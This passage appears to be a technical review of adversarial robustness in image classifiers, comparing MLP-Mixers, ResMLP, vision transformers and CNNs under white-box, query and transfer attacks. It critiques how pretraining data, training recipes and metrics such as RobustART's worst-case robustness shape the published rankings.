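White-box results for ResMLP, the Mixer's closest relative, are very hard to find. Neither Benz and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues included it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (2022) tests transfer attacks on the 36-layer ResMLP. The results for Mixers may not carry over to ResMLP, since its simpler patch mixing and lack of layer normalization change the gradients that a white-box attacker follows.

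## How much of the verdict comes from pretraining data and training recipe?

In the two main white-box comparisons, the standard ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the Mixers were apparently trained only on ImageNet-1K. Mixers depend heavily on training data. Tolstikhin and colleagues claim competitive accuracy only for Mixers trained on large datasets or with modern regularization (techniques that keep a network from memorizing its training images).

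A ViT may therefore withstand an attack better than a Mixer because of self-attention, extra pretraining images or its training recipe. When researchers train all the networks with nearly the same recipe, Mixers are still more robust than CNNs. Mixers and ViTs differ by only a few points, and which is more robust depends on the recipe and on how researchers measure robustness.

### Which weights did the studies attack?

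Benz and colleagues describe their Mixers as trained on ImageNet-1K, but public copies of the Mixer carry contradictory labels. The documentation for MMClassification, an open-source image classification toolbox, lists Mixer-B/16 and Mixer-L/16 as trained "from scratch", with weights taken from the image model library timm. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k*, however, the Mixer's designers pretrained timm's large Mixer on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K. The name and tags of the base-size model, on Hugging Face's *mixer_b16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* page, indicate the same history.

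Accuracy helps decide between the labels. A large network with too little data overfits and can end up less accurate than a smaller version. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, in percent.

| Network | Base size (B/16) | Large size (L/16) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-1K only (Benz and colleagues) | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K (Benz and colleagues) | 81.4 | 82.9 |
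| Mixer (Benz and colleagues) | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| Mixer, "from scratch" (MMClassification) | 76.7 | 72.3 |

The large ViT is 3.9 points less accurate than the base ViT without pretraining, but 1.5 points more accurate with it. The large Mixer is 4.7 points less accurate than the base Mixer, as with the ViTs without pretraining. The "from scratch" label and the description by Benz and colleagues are therefore probably right, and the label on Hugging Face is probably wrong.

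#### Same name, different accuracy

The two robustness studies also report different clean accuracies for the same architectures. Shao and colleagues report 73.8% for Mixer-B/16 and 75.7% for ViT-B/16, while Benz and colleagues report 76.5% and 81.4%. Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet it is less accurate than even the ViT-B/16 that Benz and colleagues used without that pretraining. The standard error on 50,000 validation images is about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain these gaps.

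The published descriptions don't identify the cause, but there are three possible explanations. The simplest is that the studies used different weights. Hugging Face has at least three versions of Mixer-B/16, which differ in who trained them and on what data.

The studies may also have prepared the images differently. One common procedure resizes a photograph to 256 × 256 pixels before cropping the central 224 × 224. Another resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and preserves the photograph's proportions. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested networks with various image decoders and resizing methods. The standard deviation of accuracy across the variants was 0.62 points for its Mixer-B/16 and 0.65 for its ViT-B/16. The gaps between the two robustness studies, 2.7 and 5.7 points, are about four and nine times as large, so decoding and resizing are unlikely to account for all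 of them.

The remaining candidate is the scaling of the colour values. Some networks are trained on values between −1 and 1, obtained by centring the 0-to-1 range and dividing by 0.5. Others are trained on values standardized with ImageNet's standard deviation, about 0.225 per colour. If a network trained with the first scaling is tested with the second, both the image contrast and the attacker's perturbation are about 2.2 times as large as they should be. The higher contrast lowers the network's accuracy. If this happened, the affected networks would probably look more fragile than they are. It would produce the observed losses in clean accuracy, but so would a different set of weights.

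### The same network with and without extra data

Benz and colleagues attacked two ViTs and two ResNets with and without large-scale pretraining, which gives some idea of the effect of extra data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that PGD overturns, first without and then with pretraining. The last column shows the average length of DeepFool's perturbations, and longer perturbations mean a more robust model.

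| Network | Extra data | PGD, 0.1/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 | PGD, 0.5/255 | DeepFool, l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 17.3 → 14.7 | 63.0 → 59.9 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 0.308 → 0.425 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 30.4 → 13.5 | 71.0 → 55.3 | 88.1 → 78.6 | 0.261 → 0.548 |
| ResNet-18 | Hashtagged images (SWSL) | 35.6 → 42.4 | 88.1 → 93.0 | 97.4 → 98.6 | 0.237 → 0.132 |
| ResNet-50 | Hashtagged images (SWSL) | 31.0 → 37.1 | 85.3 → 89.8 | 97.7 → 96.9 | 0.287 → 0.149 |

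The large ViT improves the most. At 0.3/255, the share of its answers that are overturned falls by 15.7 points, almost seven standard errors. The base ViT's improvement of 3.1 points is little more than one standard error, and it disappears at 0.5/255. Both ResNets become more vulnerable at 0.1/255 and 0.3/255, and DeepFool needs only about half the perturbation to fool them.

The large ViT probably gains so much because it was the most overfitted of the four. Pretraining raised its validation accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the base ViT. The ViTs are harder to compare with the ResNets because their extra data differed in kind as well as amount. The ViTs learned from a labelled collection, and the ResNets learned from photographs with user-typed hashtags. The two versions of a network may also differ in augmentation or training length. Benz and colleagues call it "nearly impossible"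 to rule out all factors other than architecture with public models.

Even so, the pairs show that the ranking of Mixers and ViTs depends strongly on which ViTs are compared. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mixers are more robust than the ViTs under PGD at 0.3/255, by about 5 points at the base size and 12 at the large size. When the same Mixers are compared with pretrained ViTs, the base Mixer leads by only 2.4 points and the large Mixer trails by 3.8.

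Attacks at 0.1/255 fool the pretrained large ViT on 13.5% of images, the large Mixer on 26.4%, and the unpretrained large ViT on 30.4%. Benz and colleagues' conclusion that ViTs are the most robust of the three architectures therefore depends heavily on ViTs that had ten times as much training data as the Mixers.

#### Does clean pretraining help at all?

Shao and colleagues conclude, from evidence on two CNNs, that pretraining on a larger dataset does not improve robustness unless it includes adversarial training. The ResNet pairs above support this conclusion and even suggest that pretraining does some harm, but the ViT-L/16 pair contradicts it.

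In a more controlled test, Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-21K and 30 more on ImageNet-1K, then compared them with versions trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Pretraining made both networks less robust to the adversarial attacks they tested, but more robust to ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and fog. On ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs corrupted in these ways, the ViT's score rose from 29.9 to 50.2, while the ResNet's rose only from 41.4 to 42.7.

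For ViT-B/16, one study found a small gain that may be due to chance, and the other found a loss. Clean pretraining clearly helped only ViT-L/16, which overfitted badly without it. Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that extra data can't improve the robustness of some lightweight architectures. But according to their appendix, they tried ImageNet-21K pretraining only on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, neither of which is lightweight.

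#### The missing Mixer

None of these studies attacks the same Mixer with and without large-scale pretraining. Tang and colleagues limited their test to two networks because of computing time.

The other pairs don't show how extra data would affect Mixer-L/16. If the effect were the same as on ViT-L/16, PGD at 0.3/255 would overturn about 43% of the Mixer's correct answers instead of 59.1%, making it the most robust network that Benz and colleagues tested. If it were the same as on ResNet-50, the share would rise to about 64%. The large Mixer shows the same sign of overfitting as the large ViT, which suggests that extra data would make it more robust. But a Mixer applies the same mixing weights to every image, as a ResNet does, and no one has established whether this or the overfitting matters more.

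The necessary weights are public. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_b16_224.goog_in21k* describes a Mixer-B/16 that Tolstikhin and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21K. It has 75.9 million parameters, 16 million more than the ImageNet-1K version, which matches the size of a final layer with 21,841 classes instead of 1,000. Attacking it on ImageNet-1K therefore requires first replacing that layer and fine-tuning the network. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_b16_224.miil_in21k_ft_in1k* describes a version already fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but it comes from a separate training effort. Comparing it with Tolstikhin and colleagues' ImageNet-1K weights would again mix the effect of the data with that of the recipe.

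### One recipe for 49 architectures

Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, RobustART, to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. They trained 49 architectures themselves on ImageNet-1K: 37 CNNs, ten transformers and two Mixers. The whole project took about 20 GPU-years.

Every network trained for at most 100 epochs in batches of 512 images, with modest augmentation (random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes). All networks used a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes.

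Tang and colleagues call their training recipe "aligned", but it is not identical across architectures. They trained CNNs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the traditional optimizer, and transformers and Mixers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The AdamW recipe also used a much smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay. They made this exception because SGD fails on transformers and Mixers.

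#### Worst-case attack robustness

The benchmark's main measure is worst-case attack robustness (WCAR). For a classifier f and a set of attacks A, it is

$$\mathrm{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]\,\prod_{a \in A}\mathbb{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

where a(x) is the image after attack a, and each indicator is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images that the network classifies correctly before any attack. An image adds to the numerator only if the network also classifies it correctly after every attack. The measure thus avoids the problem of counting errors on clean images as successful attacks.

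Of the nine attacks in the set, four use the l-infinity norm (FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and a version of PGD with momentum), three use the l2 norm, one uses the l1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), and one transfers examples from another model. Each attack comes in three sizes, which are 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5, 2 and 8 for l2.

WCAR is an upper bound on a network's true robustness, since a tenth attack could reduce it further. Tang and colleagues call it a lower bound, but it is lower only than the results of the individual attacks in the set. Wide ResNet-101, a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-50, keeps 36.6% of its correct answers under PGD at 0.5/255 but only 9.6% under all the attacks together.

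#### Transformers, then Mixers, then CNNs

In the benchmark, transformers are the most robust to adversarial attack overall, followed by Mixers and then CNNs. The five most robust networks by WCAR are ViT-B/32, ViTAE-S (a transformer with some convolutional features), DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 and Mixer-L/16. Under AutoAttack alone, Mixer-L/16 drops out and the top five are all transformers. None of these networks is among the five most accurate on clean images, four of which are CNNs.

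The table gives percentages for the smallest budgets. The last column is the share of all 50,000 validation images that the network classifies correctly both before and after every attack. It equals clean accuracy multiplied by WCAR.

| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | WCAR | Correct throughout, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Aligned | 66.7 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Aligned | 62.6 | 19.9 | 12.4 |
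| ViT-B/16 | DeiT's | 75.1 | 18.7 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | Aligned | not stated | 9.6 | below 9.6 |
| RepVGG-B3 (a CNN) | Aligned | not stated | 4.1 | below 4.1 |

Tang and colleagues give no WCAR for Mixer-L/16 in their tables, but they rank it just below ViT-B/16 (22.3%) and above Mixer-B/16 (19.9%), which didn't make the top five, so its WCAR must lie between those two values. The ranking must refer to the smallest budgets, since Mixer-B/16 is slightly ahead of ViT-B/16 at the middle ones.

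At those middle budgets, almost no images survive the attacks, so there is little to compare. Of the 31,299 images that Mixer-B/16 classifies correctly, about 31 survive all nine attacks. The corresponding number for ViT-B/16 is about 21.

The Mixer's lead over CNNs looks solid. Its WCAR is twice that of Wide ResNet-101. A less accurate network is probably scored on easier images, which raises its WCAR, but this can't explain the lead. The Mixer classifies 12.4% of all validation images correctly both before and under attack, while Wide ResNet-101 could not exceed 9.6% even if it classified every clean image correctly. Size doesn't explain the lead either, because larger networks were more robust in most families that Tang and colleagues tested, and Wide ResNet-101 is one of the larger CNNs in the benchmark.

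The ranking of ViT and Mixer is less certain. With the aligned recipe, ViT-B/16's WCAR is 2.4 points higher than the Mixer's. When Tang and colleagues trained the same ViT with the stronger augmentation from the DeiT paper, its accuracy rose by 8.5 points and its WCAR fell by 3.6, to 1.2 points below the Mixer's. When robustness is measured as a share of all images, both ViTs remain ahead of the Mixer. Tang and colleagues didn't report a Mixer trained with a comparably strong recipe, so it isn't clear whether its WCAR would fall too.

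Robustness also varies among transformers. The Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows and shrinks its feature maps in stages as a CNN does, was less robust to adversarial attacks than ViTs and DeiTs. Tang and colleagues describe its behaviour as closer to that of CNNs.

Even within one benchmark, some rankings change with the type or strength of attack. DeiTs are more robust than ResNeXts (CNNs with grouped convolutions) under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViTs are more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Benz and colleagues, however, found the ViTs much more robust than the ResNets under FGSM from 0.3/255 upwards.

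### What single ingredients do

Tang and colleagues also switched individual training techniques on and off while leaving the rest of the recipe unchanged. Several of these tests included Mixer-B/16.

Label smoothing made the Mixer more robust to PGD, raising the share of correct answers that survived at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. Tang and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, but the gain may be partly an illusion. Their appendix lists label smoothing in the aligned recipe, and the Mixer trained with that recipe has a WCAR of only 0.1% at the middle budgets. If the settings are the same, other attacks fool the network on nearly all of the images that PGD leaves intact.

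Some of those other attacks use different norms, so this doesn't prove that PGD missed examples within its budget. But the results for DeiT and ConvNeXt under AutoAttack suggest that a cross-entropy loss can make PGD less effective, and label smoothing acts directly on that loss. Comparing a Mixer trained with label smoothing to a CNN trained without it could therefore favour the Mixer more under PGD than under AutoAttack.

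The benchmark also has results for four other techniques:

- Data augmentation lowered WCAR in most cases. Tang and colleagues tried Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of one image. AugMix raised the Mixer's score on corrupted photographs from 26.6 to 40.3.
- Averaging the weights over the course of training made CNNs more robust at small budgets but had little effect on ViTs and the Mixer.
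- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly lowered adversarial robustness in most cases.
- AdamW made ResNet-50 and RegNetX, another CNN, less robust than SGD did. The choice of different optimizers for CNNs and Mixers therefore probably didn't create the Mixer's lead, since giving these CNNs the Mixer's optimizer would have made them more fragile.

Augmentation helps to explain why DeiT-B kept only about half as much accuracy as ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack in the study by Shao and colleagues. The two networks rank next to each other in RobustART, where both were trained with the aligned recipe, so the gap in the earlier study must come mostly from training, through DeiT's heavier augmentation, the ViT's extra data or both.

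### Equal recipes or each network at its best?

Researchers disagree on how to make such comparisons fair. Shao and colleagues used published weights, arguing that a common recipe could favour some architectures over others. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, called that kind of comparison unfair because it set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters beside a ViT-B with about 86 million, and because the networks differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

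Tang and colleagues shared the second objection and added that most earlier studies trained their ViTs with strong augmentation and their CNNs with none. Their own results imply that this would have put the ViTs at a disadvantage, since augmentation usually lowers adversarial robustness. Bai and colleagues, however, suspected that the comparisons had favored the transformers.

Each of these studies held something different constant.

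| Study | Training images | Recipe | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | ImageNet-21K first for the standard ViTs, ImageNet-1K alone for the Mixer | As each network's designers chose | Mixer-B/16 73.8%, ViT-B/16 75.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Same number of epochs, different optimizers and augmentation | DeiT-S 76.8%, ResNet-50 76.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Same, except for optimizer, learning rate and weight decay | Mixer-B/16 62.6%, ViT-B/16 66.7%, ResNet-50 76.3% |

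Training different architectures with the same recipe does not make them equally accurate. RobustART's Mixer-B/16 is almost 14 points less accurate than both the Mixer-B/16 that Benz and colleagues downloaded and RobustART's own ResNet-50. A hundred epochs with light augmentation suit a ResNet, but a Mixer trained only on ImageNet-1K needs stronger regularization to reach its usual accuracy. The comparison therefore shows only how robust each architecture becomes when trained this way. Because the recipe suits Mixers poorly, the result may not apply to the Mixers that people use.

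Comparing published weights is the right choice for someone deciding which of these networks to deploy, because those are the weights they would download. But when ViT-B/16 beats Mixer-B/16 in such a comparison, we can't tell whether attention, data or augmentation is responsible.

Bai and colleagues matched size and accuracy instead, which removes both the difference in scale and the problem of easier images. Without adversarial training, their DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.255/255 and their ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The transformer's lead is 4.3 points, compared with 17 between the DeiT-S and the ResNet50-32x4d that Shao and colleagues downloaded. The two comparisons use different CNNs, but the smaller gap suggests that much of a transformer's advantage in published weights comes from training. Bai and colleagues base their claim that transformers and CNNs are equally robust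 on adversarially trained networks and on patch attacks. Tang and colleagues reached the opposite overall verdict, but the two studies agree about networks without adversarial training.

Their patch attack results also show how much the training recipe can improve a CNN's robustness. The attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with optimized textures, left ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S with 47.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's augmentations, RandAugment (random image distortions) and CutMix (pasting a piece of one image into another), its accuracy under the attack rose to 52.4%.

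The same concern applies to the patch attacks that included Mixers, because the CNNs and Mixers there were also ready-made networks. A Mixer's lead over ResNet-50 in those tests could come from the augmentation in its training recipe as easily as from its architecture. Bai and colleagues didn't include a Mixer, so no study has matched one with a CNN on size, accuracy and training data at once. The closest substitute is the comparison by Benz and colleagues of three networks with similar accuracy, but their Mixer-B/16 has more than twice as many parameters as their ResNet-50.

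## How do Mixers fare when the attacker cannot see the weights?

Without the weights, an attacker must use queries or transferred examples. The two Mixers that Benz and colleagues tested are slightly more robust than ResNets to one query attack. Under the other, the two Mixers' results differ too much to clearly rank Mixers against other architectures. The success of transferred examples depends mostly on which network the attacker used to make them. Examples made on a ResNet fool a Mixer least often, those made on a ViT more often, and those made on another Mixer most of the time. ResMLP, which has hardly any white-box results, can be very vulnerable to examples made on Mixers and ViTs.

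### Query attacks

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It takes a small random step, then a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The Bandits attack also needs the class probabilities to compute the loss. It compares the loss at two nearby points to update its running estimate of the gradient.

Benz and colleagues ran each attack on 100 randomly chosen competition images. Their query averages for Bandits cover only the successful attacks, so the last column of the table counts each failed attack as using all 10,000 allowed queries.

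| Network | Boundary, l2 length (longer is more robust) | Bandits, success rate | Bandits, queries per success | Bandits, queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 3.98 | 91% | 1,307 | about 2,100 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 7.41 | 81% | 2,558 | about 4,000 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1.97 | 41% | 1,748 | about 6,600 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 1.95 | 87% | 1,697 | about 2,800 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 98% | 861 | about 1,000 |
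| ResNet-50 | 1.74 | 94% | 743 | about 1,300 |
| ResNet-18, SWSL | 1.40 | 97% | 564 | about 800 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 1.85 | 85% | 893 | about 2,300 |

#### The Boundary Attack

The Mixers' perturbations are 12% to 13% longer than ResNet-50's but only 6% to 7% longer than those of its SWSL version. Benz and colleagues give no spread for these lengths, so a difference of 0.2 might disappear on another 100 images.

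The query attacks needed perturbations two to four times as long to fool the ViTs as to fool the Mixers, but both ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining doubled the length of DeepFool's perturbations on ViT-L/16, and Benz and colleagues didn't run the query attacks on the ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K. The ViTs' greater robustness could therefore come from their pretraining data as well as from attention.

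The Boundary Attack's perturbation lengths are also loose upper bounds on the shortest perturbation that would fool each model. DeepFool, which uses gradients, fooled Mixer-B/16 with perturbations averaging 0.339 in length, about a sixth as long as the Boundary Attack's. For ViT-L/16, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were more than 13 times as long as DeepFool's. Much of the ViTs' advantage here therefore comes from how hard it is to find adversarial examples using labels alone. That difficulty matters to a real attacker, but more queries would probably reduce it.

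#### The two Mixers under Bandits

Bandits fooled Mixer-B/16 on 41 of 100 images and Mixer-L/16 on 87. The standard errors are 4.9 and 3.4 points, so the 46-point gap is more than seven times its standard error, too large to be explained by which images were sampled. It is also much larger than the gaps within the other families, which are 10 points between the two ViTs and 13 among the four ResNets.

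Despite the base Mixer's low rate, every competition image had an adversarial example within the l2 limit set for Bandits. PGD at 3/255 fooled the model on all of the images, and a perturbation that changes no colour value by more than 3/255 has an l2 length of at most 4.6. Bandits was allowed a length of 5 but found no adversarial example for 59 of the images.

It is unclear why the search failed on one Mixer and not the other. The two are almost equally robust under the Boundary Attack and under PGD at 0.3/255. Benz and colleagues ran the search with its default settings, which may suit one network and not the other. Repeated runs with different settings would help explain the result.

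Benz and colleagues conclude that the Bandits attack needs more queries against ViTs and Mixers than against CNNs and fools them less often on average. The difference in queries holds for every network in the table, with at least 1,307 per success against each ViT and Mixer and at most 893 against each ResNet. The claim about success rates is weaker for Mixers. The attack's average success rate of 64% on the two Mixers would make them the most robust family by a wide margin, but neither Mixer's rate is close to that average. Bandits fools Mixer-L/16 slightly more often than it fools the SWSL ResNet-50, so on its own Mixer-L/16 would fall among the ResNets.

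### Transfer between families

For the transfer attacks, Benz and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of eight networks with seven-step FGSM at 16/255, then tested them on the other seven. The table gives the range of raw success rates, in percent, for each pair of families and, in brackets, the percentage of the target's correct answers that the examples turn into errors.

| Examples made on | Target: ViTs | Target: Mixers | Target: ResNets |
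|---|---|---|---|
| A ViT | 85–91 (83–90) | 46–51 (35–41) | 21–41 (17–29) |
| A Mixer | 20–34 (11–27) | 80–89 (77–86) | 17–41 (14–29) |
| A ResNet | 14–18 (3–10) | 24–36 (11–20) | 49–85 (40–83) |

Subtracting clean errors makes the most difference for examples made on ResNets, because the Mixers would misclassify many of the images that appear to fool them even without an attack. ResNet-50's examples fool Mixer-L/16 on 34.5% of images, but the Mixer gets 20.0% wrong without any attack. The workshop version by Benz and colleagues includes two more ResNets, pretrained on unlabelled photographs, whose examples fool the Mixers at similar raw rates, from 26% to 34%.

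#### Mixers as targets and as sources

Benz and colleagues describe CNNs as "relatively more vulnerable" in this test and explain that adversarial examples made on CNNs transfer poorly to other architectures. Poor transfer makes a CNN a weak source of attacks on other models, but it does not show how easily the CNN itself is fooled.

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 flip 17% of Mixer-B/16's correct predictions, while examples made on Mixer-B/16 flip 27% of ResNet-50's. This could be because ResNet-50 is easier to fool, or because examples made on the Mixer transfer better.

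At least in tests with a third network, ViT-B/16, the imbalance between the Mixer and ResNet-50 arises because adversarial examples made on the Mixer transfer better, not because ResNet-50 is easier to fool. Examples made on the Mixer overturn 27% of ViT-B/16's correct answers, while those made on ResNet-50 overturn 9%. Examples made on ViT-B/16 overturn 41% of the Mixer's correct answers and 27% of ResNet-50's, so the Mixer is the easier target.

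The pattern in the table seems to reflect similarity between networks more than general robustness. Adversarial examples transfer more readily between Mixers and ViTs than between either and ResNets, except that Mixer-made examples work about equally well on ViTs and ResNets. Transfer may be easier between ViTs and Mixers because both divide the image into the same patches and use the same kind of channel-mixing MLP.

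The perturbation budget is large, and Benz and colleagues report no control with random noise of that size, so the smallest transfer rates may include errors that any disturbance of that size would cause. The test also uses adversarial examples made separately for each image, and universal perturbations transfer to Mixers much more often.

### An attack designed for Mixers

Transfer often fails because the attack exploits details of the source network that other networks don't share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (2022) proposes a remedy for Mixers that its developers call the Maxwell's demon attack. While computing the gradient, they randomly set part of each Mixer layer's input to zero:

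$$I_i \;\rightarrow\; I_i \odot M_i, \qquad M_i = \begin{cases} \text{zeros and ones drawn at random} & \text{with probability } P \\ \text{all ones} & \text{with probability } 1 - P \end{cases}$$

I_i is the table of patches and channels that enters layer i, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Each random entry of the mask M_i is 1 with probability p. With the chosen values, P = 0.7 and p = 0.8, the mask removes 14% of the entries on average. The layer's skip connection also starts from the masked input, so the removed values can't bypass the layer.

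Both mixing steps then work with incomplete information that varies at random, so the attack in effect runs against many slightly different Mixers. A perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the details of one, much as dropout discourages overfitting. The network's weights don't change, and the target model receives the finished adversarial image without any masking.

The researchers attacked Mixer-B/16, Mixer-L/16 and Mixer-Glu, a Mixer whose MLPs include multiplicative gates. They tested the resulting adversarial images on 28 target networks, starting from 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, so errors on unmodified images don't affect the results. The attacks ran for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 16.

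They added the masking to four existing attacks: PGD; MIM, which accumulates the gradient over successive steps; DIM, which randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient; and TIM, which smooths the gradient with a convolution. The table shows the fooling rate in percent for PGD and DIM, first without and then with masking. SwinMLP-B is an all-MLP relative of the Swin Transformer.

| Source and attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | SwinMLP-B | ResMLP-36 |
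|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16, PGD | 2.6 → 14.6 | 9.6 → 11.1 | 7.6 → 13.8 | 4.5 → 12.5 | 18.5 → 33.7 |
| Mixer-B/16, DIM | 6.1 → 18.0 | 7.1 → 16.7 | 7.7 → 22.5 | 12.7 → 25.2 | 26.1 → 57.8 |
| Mixer-L/16, PGD | 1.5 → 5.0 | 1.3 → 2.1 | 0.3 → 1.8 | 1.5 → 2.4 | 2.5 → 7.6 |
| Mixer-L/16, DIM | 3.7 → 11.4 | 2.5 → 11.8 | 2.1 → 15.1 | 3.4 → 14.2 | 6.9 → 44.9 |
| Mixer-Glu, PGD | 4.3 → 8.3 | 6.3 → 9.5 | 13.2 → 25.4 | 5.4 → 11.7 | 30.9 → 55.3 |
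| Mixer-Glu, DIM | 19.2 → 20.2 | 22.6 → 24.8 | 40.7 → 45.1 | 23.8 → 28.1 | 73.0 → 79.5 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 38.0%" on ResMLP is in percentage points. It comes from Mixer-L/16 with DIM, where masking raises the fooling rate from 6.9% to 44.9%. The gain is large partly because the rate without masking is so low. With Mixer-Glu, DIM alone fools ResMLP on 73.0% of images, and masking adds only 6.5 points.

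The baselines are surprisingly weak. PGD overturns 2.6% of ResNet-50's correct answers here, while Benz and colleagues overturned 27% with Mixer-B/16 examples and the same budget. Images that 28 networks all classify correctly are probably harder to attack, and running 50 steps instead of seven may fit the examples more closely to the source network. The researchers here chose P and p by their effect on the target networks, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on other networks.

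The paper reports that adversarial examples made on Mixer-B/16, using masking and two techniques developed for attacking ViTs, transfer to three CNNs better than examples made on DenseNet-201, itself a CNN. One of the three is an adversarially trained EfficientNet. The DenseNet examples were made without masking, so the comparison doesn't show that Mixers are better source models in general. The paper also claims to be the first study of transfer from Mixers, but Benz and colleagues had already used them as source models.

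The journal version, *Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), raises the maximum gain to 55.9%, although its abstract doesn't give the source or target network for that figure. According to a figure caption, masking also made Mixer-B/16 examples more effective against two adversarially trained ResNet-50s and a ResNet-152 with a denoising defence.

#### What the attack implies for ResMLP

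ResMLP-36 is much more vulnerable to adversarial examples from Mixer-Glu than any other network in the table. Under DIM without masking, its fooling rate is 73.0%, compared with 40.7% for DeiT-B, the next highest. The lack of attention and convolution can't be the only cause, because SwinMLP-B also lacks them and its rate is only 23.8%.

The choice of source model also matters. Adversarial images made with plain PGD on Mixer-L/16 fool ResMLP only 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% for VGG-16, an older CNN. An attacker with ResMLP's own weights could do at least as well as any transfer attack, but that is not very informative at a budget of 16/255, where white-box attacks defeat almost any network without adversarial training.

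### Later transfer tests

More recent studies use stronger attacks and include Mixers or ResMLP among their targets. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on 14 networks. They used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows success rates in percent. I-FGSM is the iterative version of FGSM, and gMLP is another network built from MLPs.

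| Attack on ResNet-50 | Seven CNNs | Four transformers | Mixer-B | ResMLP | gMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19–49 | 3.8–5.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 29–59 | 5.9–7.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| DIM | 35–70 | 10.4–12.1 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Feature permutation | 40–75 | 24.6–26.2 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| DIM with feature permutation | 49–82 | 29.7–33.2 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.9 |

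Under every attack, all three MLP networks are more vulnerable than the transformers but less vulnerable than the CNNs. This agrees with the ResNet row of Benz and colleagues' matrix, although the attacks here used half the budget and five times as many images. Mixer-B and ResMLP are almost equally vulnerable, so ResMLP's unusual vulnerability to adversarial examples made on Mixer-Glu doesn't extend to those made on a ResNet.

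Feature permutation shuffles values within ResNet-50's feature maps while the attacker computes the gradient. Wu and Luo argue that this makes the CNN combine distant parts of the image, as ViTs and MLP networks do. Their own comparison gives this explanation limited support. The version in the table, which swaps each value only with a direct neighbour, fools Mixer-B on 30.2% of images, while a version that shuffles values across the whole map fools it on 18.5%. The two versions also differ in which layer and how many channels they shuffle, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

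The choice of attack affects the success rate more than whether the target is a Mixer or a transformer. Switching from I-FGSM to the strongest combination raises the success rate on Mixer-B by 27 points, while Mixer-B and ViT-B differ by 4 to 7 points across attacks.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found a similarly large effect in a benchmark of more than 30 attack methods. It uses ten main networks, including Mixer-B, as both sources and targets, and 5,000 images that all the targets classify correctly. At 8/255, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 leave the targets with an average accuracy of 87.8%. The best combination of optimizer and image transformations lowers accuracy to 42.4%, averaged over all sources and targets. These averages don't show Mixer-B's accuracy separately.

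Li and colleagues criticize earlier studies for testing new methods only on top of basic attacks, which are easier to improve. The Maxwell's demon results fit that criticism, since masking adds 24 points to PGD on Mixer-Glu but only 6.5 to DIM when the target is ResMLP. Li and colleagues also note that many studies skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed model would apply to its input. Including these steps raised average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%.

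When the examples come from ViTs, ResMLP again stands out. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used four transformers as sources, with 30 steps and a budget of 16. Attention tends to make the patches' vectors more alike in deeper layers, and the attack chooses a perturbation that speeds this up. It doesn't need the correct label.

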